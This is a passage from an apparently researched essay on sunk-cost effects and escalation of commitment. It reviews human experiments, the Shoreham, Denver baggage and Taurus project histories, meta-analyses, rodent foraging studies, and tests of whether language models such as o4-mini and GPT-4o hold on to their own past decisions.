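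In another scenario, flights to Cancún and Montreal fall on the same weekend and neither ticket is refundable. Participants leaned towards the trip they liked less if it had cost more, again even when friends had bought the tickets. The seats were of equal quality, so participants were less likely to be treating the price as a sign of a better trip. A wish to spare the friend's feelings does not seem to explain the effect either. Olivola found no sign that it depended on how close the participant was to the payer, and in the cheesecake scenario it appeared even when the buyer was a stranger. It also did not depend on whether the payer would see the choice.

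A person who neither paid for the cake nor decided to buy it has no earlier choice to justify, so self-justification cannot fully explain the sunk-cost effect. Staw's result could still be right, because money already spent may influence people whoever decided to spend it, and influence them more if the decision was theirs. If so, a new manager who took over a failing project would still be influenced by the money spent on it.

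Waste avoidance fits Olivola's findings better, because an uneaten slice is wasted whoever bought it. Two preprints cast doubt on that explanation too. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four experiments with 1,481 people, some of them using scenarios in which the resource could be reused if the plan was dropped. Another person's effort still made participants more likely to persist, in one experiment more than their own effort did. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* used an actual task instead of scenarios, and participants again persisted more after a partner had put in effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision. This does not contradict Olivola, who asked whether being seen changes the sunk cost effect, not whether it makes people persist in general.

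*Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) found an equally large sunk-cost effect whether a vignette began by asking participants to imagine themselves or a man called Bradley. Bradley had both paid and had to make the decision, so this result is better evidence of how people expect others to treat their own costs.

The preprint on waste-free scenarios offers some evidence that other people's investments influence decisions through social expectations. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, likewise argues that people stick with failing plans mainly to protect their reputation and relationships. If that is right, an order to stop should work quite well when it comes from the person who made the investment, because it removes the expectation that kept the other person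 going. A simple test would be to have the friend who drove 45 minutes for the cheesecake tell the guest to leave it.

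## The Shoreham reactor and the Denver baggage system: managers against cancellation

Nobody tried to stop the participants in the experiments described so far. Managers of large projects often face opponents with some power to cancel those projects, so project histories are a better place to look for resistance to cancellation. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which spent more than 5 billion dollars on a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, and abandoned it before it entered service.

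LILCO proposed the plant in the mid-1960s to meet growing demand for electricity. The New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996) lists the company's successive estimates.

| Date of estimate | Planned size | Cost | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | Not yet chosen | $65–75 million | Not given |
| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124 million | 1973 |
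| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 megawatts | $560 million | 1977 |
| Outcome | 820 megawatts | $5.6 billion | 1985 |

The final cost was about 26 times the 1969 estimate, which was the first for a plant of the final size. It was at least 75 times the original estimate, but that comparison is unfair to LILCO, which had not yet decided how large the plant would be. About $2 billion of the total went to borrowing costs, which grew with every delay.

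In a 1982 brochure, LILCO blamed Shoreham's cost on inflation, interest rates, organised opponents and changing safety rules. Davis (2018) accepts most of this explanation in *Showdown at Shoreham*, a sympathetic account. New rules sometimes forced the company to tear out equipment it had already installed, which disturbed other equipment nearby. The state's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity prices, accepted less of the explanation. In 1985 it attributed 1.4 billion dollars of the cost to management's mistakes and made LILCO's shareholders bear that part.

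Pressure to stop came mainly from local government. Suffolk County had encouraged LILCO to build the plant, but turned against it in the early 1980s over safety. In 1983 the county withdrew from planning how to evacuate residents after an accident, and LILCO needed an evacuation plan to get an operating licence. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could buy LILCO and close the plant.

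### Four kinds of cause

Ross and Staw sort the causes of escalation into four groups:

- Project causes are the economics of the project itself, such as a large expected return or a high cost of closing it.
- Psychological causes include self-justification and over-optimism.
- Social causes come from other people, for example the wish not to lose face in front of rivals or the public.
- Organisational causes arise when jobs, finances and political alliances come to depend on the project.

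In their temporal model, the project's economics matter most at the beginning, psychological and social pressures once bad results arrive, and organisational pressures in the late stages, when the project is hard to separate from the organisation around it.

The history of Shoreham fits this order reasonably well. In the 1960s LILCO had a plausible business case, with rising demand and the prospect of cheap fuel. By 1984 its directors were defending the company as well as the reactor. LILCO argued in a federal court that the county's refusal to help could cost it the licence and "spell financial doom and bankruptcy for the company".

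A single case is a weak test of the order, though. Any long and expensive project threatens its owner's finances more at the end than at the beginning. Psychological pressures are also harder to see in public records than debts are, so they could have stayed strong throughout.

### How LILCO kept the plant alive

Utilities normally charge customers only for plants that already produce power. LILCO needed money long before Shoreham could earn any, so from 1974 it asked the commission to let it charge customers for some of the construction costs. The commission granted many rate increases. Suffolk County later sued, alleging that LILCO and its officers had lied about the construction schedule in eight of the commission's proceedings.

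The courts did not settle whether LILCO had lied. According to the federal appeals court's opinion, *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Company* (Second Circuit, 1990), a jury found that the company and its former president, Wilfred Uhl, had committed fraud in three of the eight proceedings, and cleared three other officers completely. The trial judge, Weinstein (1989), disagreed in *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Co*. He thought the company had made its forecasts in good faith, and attributed them to "misplaced optimism", inexperience and events beyond its control. He conceded that a reasonable jury could take the other view, but overturned the verdict because he thought the anti-racketeering law behind the lawsuit did not apply to electricity rates. The appeals court upheld the judgment for LILCO on different grounds.

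LILCO's optimistic forecasts helped keep Shoreham funded whether or not the company believed them, but they count as resistance to cancellation only if it knew they were wrong. The best evidence would be its engineers' internal completion dates. If those were later than the dates LILCO gave the commission, the company was hiding the delay.

LILCO's other actions were mostly open and lawful. When the county withdrew from evacuation planning, the company went ahead with its own plan, which federal officials tested in 1986 and approved without the county. It also joined a lawsuit against the county and unsuccessfully sought damages. Long Island residents suspected less open pressure as well. The Senate Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation held a hearing on allegations of improper outside influence over the licensing process, but the hearing does not establish that the allegations were true.

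In 1985 LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5 per cent of its capacity, although the county was still opposed and the company did not have a full licence. LILCO's officials told the New York State Comptroller that they had expected to get the licence and that waiting would only have added to the cost. That is plausible, given how much the company had borrowed. Whatever the motive, the test made the plant more expensive to abandon, because even limited use makes fuel and equipment radioactive. Disposing of the contaminated fuel later cost 115 million dollars.

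In the spring of 1988 the Long Island Power Authority offered to buy LILCO's shares at $8.75, then $10, then $12. LILCO's board rejected all three offers. It may have been protecting the plant, or may just have thought the price too low. The authority proposed $21.50 a share in 1994, after LILCO's finances had begun to recover.

During these years, no authority had given LILCO a binding order to abandon the plant. The county could campaign against Shoreham and refuse to help, but only the federal nuclear regulator could decide on the licence. LILCO was therefore resisting cancellation by trying to prevent a decision to stop, rather than by disobeying one.

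### Paying the company to stop

The dispute ended with a settlement that Governor Mario Cuomo negotiated between LILCO and New York State in 1988 and 1989. LILCO promised never to operate Shoreham as a nuclear plant and to hand it over for dismantling. In return, the state agreed to restore the company's finances through a series of rate increases and to arrange an end to some of the lawsuits against it. LILCO's customers would pay for $4.2 billion of the plant's cost over 40 years.

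In April 1989 the federal regulator licensed LILCO to run Shoreham at full power. Two months later, the company's board and shareholders approved the settlement and gave up the plant anyway. If attachment to the reactor had been the main reason for LILCO's long fight, the licence was its best opportunity to reject the settlement and keep the plant.

The financial terms suggest a different reason. Much of Shoreham's cost was not truly sunk, because LILCO could hope to recover it from its customers if the plant went into service. Suppose that a utility has spent 3 billion dollars on a plant and needs another 1 billion to finish it, but that the electricity will be worth only 0.6 billion. Finishing wastes 0.4 billion. If the regulator lets the utility collect the full 4 billion once the plant runs, and nothing if the utility abandons it, the company's own gain from finishing is

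$$4 - 1 = 3 \text{ billion}$$

It is then in the company's interest to finish the plant, even though stopping would be better for everyone as a whole. If the regulator lets the company recover the 3 billion already spent whether or not it finishes the plant, the company gains nothing by continuing.

LILCO's actual position was less extreme, because it had already charged customers for some of the cost and its shareholders lost $1.4 billion. But the settlement changed its incentives in the same way, by letting it recover most of its spending without running the plant. These new incentives explain the timing of its retreat better than a change of heart does. The settlement was worse for customers, and in 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for a plant that had never supplied it with power.

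LILCO's persistence in the later years may not have been a mistake. By 1985 it had spent most of the money and had a plant that could produce about 800 megawatts. Weinstein found that if the county and state had cooperated, Shoreham would have been running, and LILCO, its shareholders and possibly its customers would have been better off. But the legislature expected that opening the plant would raise rates further. Whether it made sense to finish depended heavily on the chance of getting a licence despite local opposition.

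### How Denver gave up its baggage system

Denver abandoned a failing project much faster. *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) traces the city's withdrawal from the computerised baggage system at its new airport through four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the earlier decision, looking for an alternative, and carrying out an exit. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes each phase in detail.

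In 1992 Denver gave BAE Automated Systems a $175.6 million contract to carry luggage around the whole airport in 3,100 automatic carts. Problems with the system helped cause the airport to miss its planned opening in October 1993. In April 1994, the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. So much went wrong that the test had to stop, and the reporters saw clothes and other belongings lying beneath the tracks.

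The public failure of the test made the problem undeniable, but for a time it also made Mayor Wellington Webb more committed to the baggage system. He postponed the airport's opening indefinitely and promised to keep it closed until he had seen the system work.

The second phase began when the city looked at what the delay was costing. It had to repay the bonds that had financed the airport, and each day of delay cost about 1 million dollars. At that rate, six months of delay cost more than the entire baggage contract. The city stopped asking how to make the carts work and started asking how to open the airport. Webb could see the difference even if he still cared about the money already spent, because waiting would add a large future cost.

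In the third phase, an outside consultant assessed the system and supported a conventional alternative, in which staff would move luggage with tugs and carts. The consultant's report was also politically useful, because it let city officials change course while blaming BAE, rather than themselves, for the failure.

Webb also avoided calling the new arrangement a replacement. He described it as "temporary" and as a "future backup system", so the city did not have to announce that its original decision had been wrong. This fits the laboratory finding that people retreat more easily when failure threatens them less. The city thus made its retreat acceptable partly by being less than frank.

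United Airlines tried to block the switch to manual baggage handling. It had ordered an automated system for its own concourse before the city decided to extend the idea to the whole airport. The city negotiated and split the contract so that United could continue with BAE on a simpler, partly automated system for its concourse. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and nearly $2 billion over budget.

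United's behavior is a clearer example of resistance to cancellation than anything LILCO did, because United tried to reverse another party's decision to stop. It partly succeeded. Its reasons are harder to establish. It may have objected because it had already put considerable effort into automation, or because it had flights to run from that concourse and stood to gain from faster baggage handling.

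The settlement with United also helped the city end its commitment to the automated baggage system. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review uses Ross and Staw's term "deinstitutionalisation" for moving a project out of the core of an organisation. Once United was responsible for the remaining automated system, the city no longer had to treat it as a defining part of the new airport.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

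Denver's baggage system failed in front of reporters, but the faults of an unfinished computer system are usually visible only to the people building it, and they may prefer to say nothing. Smith and Keil (2003) propose in *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects* that a person who knows of a problem reports it only after judging first that someone ought to, then that the responsibility is theirs, and finally that they are willing to accept the consequences. The person may stay silent at any of these steps, so a project may look healthy to its directors even though nobody has lied.

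Something similar happened with Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's project to computerise the transfer of shares. By the end of 1989 several people doubted it but would not say so publicly, because Taurus had come to seem essential to London's position as a financial centre. Peter Rawlins, who became the exchange's chief executive that November, later recalled that everyone he asked told him to leave the project alone.

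In mid-1992 Rawlins learned that the exchange had spent 14 million pounds adapting a purchased software package, against an original estimate of 1 million for the whole adaptation, and that the work was only half done. That December, three years after work had begun, the consulting firm Andersen reported that the system was "not designed, let alone built".

Silence was part of the trouble, but plenty of bad news did reach Rawlins. The exchange announced repeated delays in 1991, and he said afterwards that he had considered stopping the project that year. Although he had inherited Taurus and had no original decision of his own to defend, he let it run for more than three years. Giving a failing project to a new manager is therefore not a dependable remedy, at least when the new manager expects a fight over cancelling it and has other things to do.

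Rawlins expected resistance. When he decided to cancel Taurus, he commissioned a second report so that the board could not dismiss the first. It came from Coopers & Lybrand, one of whose partners was overseeing the project. He looked for a simpler replacement and prepared influential people in private. He recalled that they were terrified and "fighting to find some reason to carry on". He also offered to take the blame, and he resigned in March 1993, on the day the board met to hear his case for cancellation.

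Most of this account comes from Rawlins, who had an interest in how it sounded. He said he had been planning to leave that year anyway, which made the sacrifice smaller. But his preparations were realistic, because the project had already survived one cancellation. The exchange had dropped an earlier version of Taurus in March 1989, when its estimated cost reached £60 million, and an industry committee had agreed on a new design by the end of the year. The second version cost the exchange over £80 million, and financial firms in the City spent an estimated £400 million more preparing for it.

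### A manager with something to hide

A manager has a stronger career motive to continue a bad project when cancelling it would reveal that the manager had chosen badly. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) present a formal model of this, in which the manager knows something about the project that the owners do not.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers choose a good project 80 per cent of the time, and the others do so 40 per cent of the time. A manager privately discovers that their project is bad. If they cancel it, the board learns that they chose a bad project, and should revise its estimate that they are skilled from 50 per cent to

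$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 25\%$$

If the manager continues, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will have moved to another job before anyone can tell whether the project was good. The board then has no reason to change its estimate, provided that managers with good and bad projects alike continue. Otherwise the failure comes out and the estimate falls to 25 per cent, as before. On average, the manager who continues has a reputation of

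$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 35\%$$

which is better than 25 per cent. If pay and promotion depend on reputation, and the company bears the cost of continuing, the manager should carry on.

The amount already spent plays no part in this calculation, but the manager's private information is essential. If the board had seen the same bad report, it would put the chance that the manager was skilled at 25 per cent whether or not the project continued, so the manager would gain nothing by going on. Harrison and Harrell (1993) tested this in an experiment and found that people were more inclined to continue a failing project when they had both private information and a personal incentive to continue.

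This suggests a way to tell a concern for reputation apart from self-justification. Showing the board everything the manager knows should remove the concern for reputation but may not affect self-justification. Webb renewed his commitment after reporters had seen the baggage test fail, which is slight evidence that reputation in this narrow sense is not the whole explanation.

The same reasoning applies to groups. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the politicians and officials who kept Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, going were serving their own interests. The British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles made it hard for either country to withdraw. Taxpayers in the two countries bore the loss instead of the decision-makers. On this account, the decisions were wasteful for the countries but not necessarily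 irrational for the people who made them.

If managers escalate out of private interest, teaching them about sunk costs will do little good, because they already understand the situation. Controls can help, but managers have a reason to evade them. The same essay mentions a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from escalating. Some officers evaded the measures, although the bank's results seem to have improved overall.

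### The trouble with famous failures

Researchers usually choose projects like Shoreham and Taurus because they went badly, which makes persistence look worse than it is. Suppose 100 projects run into trouble and the managers insist on continuing all of them. Sixty recover and 40 end in expensive failure. Someone who studies only the 40 will find stubborn managers in every case and may conclude that stubbornness causes failure, even though most of the projects with stubborn managers recovered. Projects that managers closed at the first sign of trouble are also missing from the research, because few people write about them.

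A survey of information-systems auditors, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review, suggested that 30 to 40 per cent of computing projects show some degree of escalation. This figure depends on the auditors' judgement, and an auditor who knows that a project ended badly can easily see escalation in decisions that were reasonable at the time. It also does not measure how many managers opposed an attempt to stop their projects.

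Lessons about how to stop a project have the same weakness. Denver and Taurus both ended in retreat after an outside consultant's report, but that doesn't show that such reports are effective. The exchange had commissioned an earlier outside review of Taurus from Coopers & Lybrand in August 1991. It found the project feasible but late, and the board approved more money. To learn whether outside reviews help, a researcher would have to collect projects that had one and count how many continued anyway.

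The histories are least useful for judging whether resistance grows as work accumulates. LILCO fought hardest in the 1980s, when it had spent billions, but the county and the state were also trying hardest to stop it then. It had already pressed on against organised opponents at licensing hearings as early as 1970, before it began building. It may have fought harder later only because there was more opposition.

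## What pooled studies show, and whether persistence is a mistake

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the precise ones, to guard against relying on a single result that might be a fluke. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, used this method to compare the proposed causes of escalation, which researchers had rarely tested against each other in 35 years of work. *The psychology of project termination* reports that 34 causes have been proposed since 1978, and cites Sleesman and colleagues as finding that three have been studied much more than the rest: sunk costs, self-justification and nearness to completion. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites the same meta-analysis to show that escalation has different kinds of causes. These range from protecting one's image to lacking information, and only some are errors of reasoning.

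Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, asked the narrower question of whether money already spent makes people continue. They pooled 100 comparisons from studies published between 1976 and 2013, and expressed each result as

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

where $M_{\text{high}}$ and $M_{\text{low}}$ are the average responses of people with high and low sunk costs, and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ within a group.

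| Type of decision | Comparisons | Average $d$ | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using something already paid for | 38 | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
| Putting more money into a project | 62 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| Both together | 100 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

The two types of decision did not differ significantly. If responses follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.50 means that the average person with high sunk costs is more willing to continue than about 69 per cent of people with low sunk costs. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for computing projects.

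Roth and colleagues warn that many of these experiments, especially those about projects, did not separate the effect of money already spent from the effects of other things that varied with it, such as the progress made in the aircraft vignette. Studies that controlled for such confounds found somewhat larger effects, although the difference was only marginally significant. They should have found smaller effects if the completion effect had inflated the average.

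The effect also varies widely between studies. In Roth and colleagues' model for project decisions, the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across studies, nearly twice the average effect, even after allowing for the differences they coded. In some settings people probably ignore past spending or even react against it. For example, in a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007), players spent a limited budget on sailing to islands and digging for treasure. Most ignored the cost of reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging or leave.

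Knowing economics did not significantly reduce the effect in either type of decision. For things already paid for, the effect faded as more time passed since the payment, much as it did for the theatre tickets in Ohio. For projects, however, it was stronger when a long time separated the first investment from the next one. Of all the pooled results, this comes closest to supporting the idea that commitment grows as a project goes on. But Roth and colleagues were comparing different studies with each other, and they judged the delay from phrases such as "several weeks later". They also measured elapsed time, which is not the same as accumulated work.

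### Repeating the original experiments

A meta-analysis can't correct for exaggerated results in the studies it pools. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 more comparisons with no effect to bring their average down to 0.2, so unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the whole result. But that calculation assumes the published figures are accurate. Repeating the experiments is a better check, preferably with a method and analysis fixed in advance.

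None of three attempts to replicate Staw's experiment clearly succeeded, so the evidence for the effect of personal responsibility is weaker than its fame suggests. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports an attempt with 365 participants, who did not escalate but invested more in the projects that looked more promising. Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of checking intuitive answers predicted who would escalate. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) had mixed results. A preregistered attempt in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

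Evidence from a bank supports Staw more strongly. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied the bank whose loan officers evaded its controls, and found that escalation fell when the bank monitored its decision-makers more closely or gave the decision to someone else. Officers who evaded the controls resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings, and then committed more to those borrowers. This behavior is much closer to resistance to cancellation than anything in the pooled experiments.

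Larger studies support the existence of Arkes and Blumer's effect, but give less support for the size they reported. Olivola had at least 150 people in each condition of his experiments, compared with 17 to 19 in the theatre-ticket groups, and still found that sunk costs mattered. But the effect was much weaker when Zhu and Feldman repeated the tent study, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found only a slight effect when prices were random.

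Nearly all of this evidence concerns money, whereas a language-model agent spends steps and computing time. Soman (2001) found that sunk costs affected people less when they had spent time instead of money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated his studies with 821 participants and again found a difference between time and money in the first study. Bogdanov (2026) notes that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an apparent sunk-cost effect for mental effort. But the preprints on waste-free scenarios found that people persist more after they or a partner have put in effort, so whether effort produces the effect remains open. Still, the best-established human effect involves money, the investment an agent is least likely to make.

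### When past spending is a reason to continue

Even a well-replicated tendency to persist might not be a mistake. In a 2007 paper quoted at length in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that past spending usually carries information about a project's future. Their argument depends on the hazard, the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. A rational decision-maker can ignore the amount already spent only if the hazard never changes.

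Three invented cases show what difference this makes. An engineer looks for a fault that is equally likely to be in any of ten places. A gambler rolls a die until it shows a six. A researcher works on a problem that has an even chance of being solvable, and if it is solvable, each attempt has an even chance of solving it. After $n$ failures, the researcher's hazard is

$$h_n = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{1 + 2^n}$$

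because each failure makes it less likely that a solution exists.

| Failed attempts so far | Engineer | Gambler | Researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| 6 | 25% | 17% | 0.8% |

Six failures give the engineer a good reason to continue and the researcher a good reason to stop, but they should make no difference to the gambler. If each place costs 1 unit to check, the engineer should expect to spend 5.5 units when the search begins, but only 2.5 more after finding six places empty. If finding the fault is worth 5 units, the search is therefore not worth starting, but it is worth continuing after those six checks.

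McAfee and colleagues believe that greater spending usually means success is nearer, as in the engineer's case. That is plausible for a building but less so for a product that keeps failing its tests. An AI agent could be in either position. It might be searching a finite list of files for a bug, or trying one fix after another for a problem it cannot solve with its tools.

They give two further reasons to persist. A large loss suggests that the project's results vary widely, which is valuable to someone who can keep the gains from a good year and quit after another bad one. People with little time left have less chance to recover what they put into something new, so they may be right to stay with what they have.

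*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds an argument from Hoeffler (2008) that someone who keeps dropping projects before finishing them never learns what any of them was worth. The essay describes a simple program that always picks the option it rates most valuable but overestimates new ones. It never commits the sunk-cost fallacy, but it also never completes anything, because a new project always looks better. Some reluctance to switch would correct for that overestimate. Switching also uses up resources, and the more it uses, the less often a sensible decision-maker will switch.

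A reputation for finishing things can also be valuable. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* cites a finding by Dorison and colleagues (2022) that people place more trust in those who honour sunk costs. This differs from the manager who continues a project to hide a bad choice, because observers here can know all about the project and still prefer someone who sticks with it.

These arguments are hard to test. The essay predicts that young people should show the effect more than old people, since they have more to learn, and Roth and colleagues found a smaller effect among older adults in decisions about using things already paid for. But the argument about limited time implies the opposite, that people should persist more as their time runs out. Because the arguments together could explain either result, this finding gives them little support.

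A published reply to the essay also points out that the essay cites a study as evidence that spreading responsibility across a group encourages sunk-cost thinking, when the study found that it reduced the effect. The reply questions the essay's view that wanting to prove oneself right is a rational reason to continue. Once a decision has turned out badly, more spending can't make it a good one, although it may help persuade other people that it was.

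Persistence is easiest to defend in the aircraft vignette and the project histories, where past spending could have helped the decision-maker predict the future. It is much harder to defend in experiments that removed this information, such as the TV dinners, the counting task and Olivola's flights. In principle, such information also can't explain the difference between Staw's two groups of students, because both groups knew the same things about the company.

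A true sunk-cost effect probably exists, but it tends to be small when researchers remove the good reasons for continuing. The much larger gap in the aircraft vignette may come more from the plane being nearly finished than from the money already spent. The smaller effects are therefore a better starting point for using human evidence to predict how strongly an AI agent will persist.

### Mice, rats and people waiting for a reward

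Arkes and Ayton (1999) argued that animals do not show the sunk cost effect. They reviewed the reported cases and found none that was unambiguous. In one of the experiments they cited, Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) tested how fiercely mother mice defended their litters against a male intruder. Some mothers had raised four pups from the start. Others had raised eight, but the experimenters removed four of the pups a few hours before the test. The second group had invested more in their young, yet the two groups were equally aggressive. Mothers who still had eight pups fought harder, as expected if mothers respond to future benefits rather than past effort.

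Arkes and Ayton concluded that human adults apply a sensible rule, "don't waste", where it does not fit. If the sunk-cost effect depends on such a rule, human writing would be an obvious place for a language model to learn it. Wikenheiser and Redish (2012), in *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, describe a related view that the effect requires complex thought which other animals probably lack.

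Sweis and colleagues (2018) challenged both ideas by giving mice, rats and humans very similar tasks. According to the abstract that Bownds (2018) reprints in *When persistence doesn't pay*, all three species showed similar sensitivity to sunk costs. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, explain how the tasks work:

1. A mouse or rat runs around a circuit of four "restaurants", each with its own flavour of food. A human moves through four galleries of short videos.
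2. On arrival, the subject learns how long the wait will be, from 1 to 30 seconds. The animals hear a tone whose pitch indicates the delay, and the humans see a download bar.
3. The subject can skip the offer, or accept it and start the countdown.
4. During the countdown, the subject can quit at any time and move on, but loses the reward.

The session has a time limit, so waiting for one reward leaves less time to earn others. Suppose a rat accepts a 15-second offer and has waited 5 seconds, and on another lap accepts a 25-second offer and has waited 15. In both cases it has 10 seconds left to wait for the same food. A rat that cared only about the future would be equally likely to quit in either case, but Sweis and colleagues found that subjects were less likely to quit when they had already waited longer. Time spent deciding whether to accept the offer had no such effect.

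*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2022) argues that this pattern could come from attrition bias, a statistical error that arises when the cases that remain in a comparison are no longer alike. Suppose a rat is very hungry on half its laps and slightly hungry on the rest. When very hungry, it accepts both the 25-second and the 15-second wait and never quits. When slightly hungry, it accepts only the 15-second wait, and quits 40 per cent of the time when 10 seconds remain. Overall, it would quit 20 per cent of the shorter waits at that point and none of the longer ones. The rat would seem to care about the time it had invested, but the difference would arise because it accepts the longer wait only when very hungry.

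Redish and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, agree that Ott's model produces an apparent sunk-cost effect but disagree about why. When they changed the model so that the simulated animal accepted every offer, attrition bias fell substantially, but the effect remained just as strong. They attribute the effect instead to the model's threshold for quitting, which changes as the animal waits. This, they argue, amounts to letting the time already spent affect the decision.

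They also found that the effect appeared mainly after subjects had accepted offers worse than those they usually took. Once the remaining wait was short enough that the subject would normally accept it, the time already spent stopped mattering. This held in five of the six data sets, all except the one from humans tested in person. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* offers some independent support from a different experiment, in which mice often returned to a lever that required an unreasonably high number of presses and kept pressing until they got the reward.

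The dispute over attrition is not fully settled, but the animal evidence is good enough to weaken the argument that a language model showing a sunk-cost effect must have learned it from human text. If mice can show the effect without having read anything or worried about their reputation, it doesn't have to come from human culture. A language model might have copied it from text, or acquired it another way, such as by being rewarded for completing tasks. The mouse experiments are not evidence about resistance to cancellation, because the mice were free to leave whenever they liked and nobody tried to make them go.

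## The investment experiment repeated on language models

A language model that has learned the human habit of defending earlier decisions should show it in Staw's exercise. Barkett and colleagues gave the exercise to o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran the exercise and three variations 6,500 times in total.

In the version closest to Staw's, o4-mini plays a financial executive. It reads ten years of results for a company's consumer and industrial divisions and gives one of them 10 million dollars for research. Five years later in the story, the model learns how that division has done and divides another 20 million dollars between the two. In half of the runs, it instead plays a newly hired executive whose predecessor made the first choice. Barkett and colleagues picked the predecessor's division at random.

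Staw had students write their names on every page of the case to make them feel responsible for the decision. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement.

| Who made the first choice | How it turned out | Average given to the same division, out of 20 million | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
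| The model | Badly | 4.65 million | 0.88 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | 5.18 million | 1.08 million |
| The model | Well | 14.41 million | 2.08 million |
| A predecessor | Well | 14.19 million | 2.06 million |

Staw's students gave the most to a division that they had chosen and then seen fail. With o4-mini, that division got the least. The comparison that Staw used, between deciders who made the first choice and deciders who inherited it, gives

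$$D_{\text{failure}} = 4.65 - 5.18 = -0.53 \qquad D_{\text{success}} = 14.41 - 14.19 = 0.22$$

in millions. Self-justification predicts that $D_{\text{failure}}$ is the larger of the two. Here it is the smaller, and it is below zero.

The difference after a failure is statistically significant but comes to less than 3 per cent of the budget. Changing the result from bad to good moved the allocation by 9 to 10 million. One model's answers vary so little when it gets the same task again that even the small difference after a failure amounts to 0.54 standard deviations. That figure isn't comparable with the average sunk-cost effect of 0.50 in the pooled human studies, where the standard deviation measures how much people differ.

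The prompts also warned only the responsible executive that its job was at risk, so they differed in more than who made the first choice. That warning may have made the model slightly more cautious. The model's own first choices, unlike the predecessor's, were not random. If o4-mini usually started with the same division, part of the difference in results could come from the divisions themselves.

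Barkett and colleagues call this behavior "rational divestment". Taking money away from a failing division is sensible if recent results predict future ones, but the exercise has no correct answer to check the model against. A model that simply backed whichever division had done better lately would produce much the same table. People may follow such a rule too, as they seem to have done in the failed 2021 replication. So o4-mini may not behave very differently from people who take the test today, though it does differ from Staw's students in 1976.

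Like Staw, Barkett and colleagues did not vary the size of the first investment, so their experiment is a test of responsibility only.

### An earlier test on twenty models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* had already compared how models treat their own past decisions and other people's, in one of the 30 tests it ran on 20 models. Each case in the escalation test describes a past decision and gives evidence that the other choice would have been better. The model then states how strongly it intends to change the decision, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The prompt attributes the decision to the model in one version and to somebody else in the other.

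The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model puts its intention at 70 per cent for its own decision and 80 per cent for somebody else's, it scores

$$\frac{80 - 70}{80} = 0.125$$

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 0.12 on average, so it held on to its own decisions slightly more, as people do, while o4-mini did the opposite. Both effects are small and come from different models and prompts, so they barely conflict. The study ranked escalation 21st of the 30 biases by their average across the models.

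On two of the other tests, the models' average scores went strongly against the human pattern. People tend to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. Investors call this the disposition effect, and it resembles escalation. The models preferred to sell the share that had fallen. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the full human pattern, GPT-4o scored −0.84. People also tend to favour the existing arrangement, but the models leaned towards changing it, and GPT-4o scored −0.43. These results fit with o4-mini's readiness to take money away from a failing division, although an investor who simply follows recent price movements would also sell the share that had fallen.

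These results are not direct evidence about sunk costs. The escalation test contains no mention of money already spent, and none of the other 29 tests was designed to measure the sunk-cost effect. But Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reuse the tests in *CogBias* and list sunk cost among the categories the tests cover. A reader who relied on that description could easily mistake 30,000 test cases for evidence about sunk costs.

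### Advice and joint decisions

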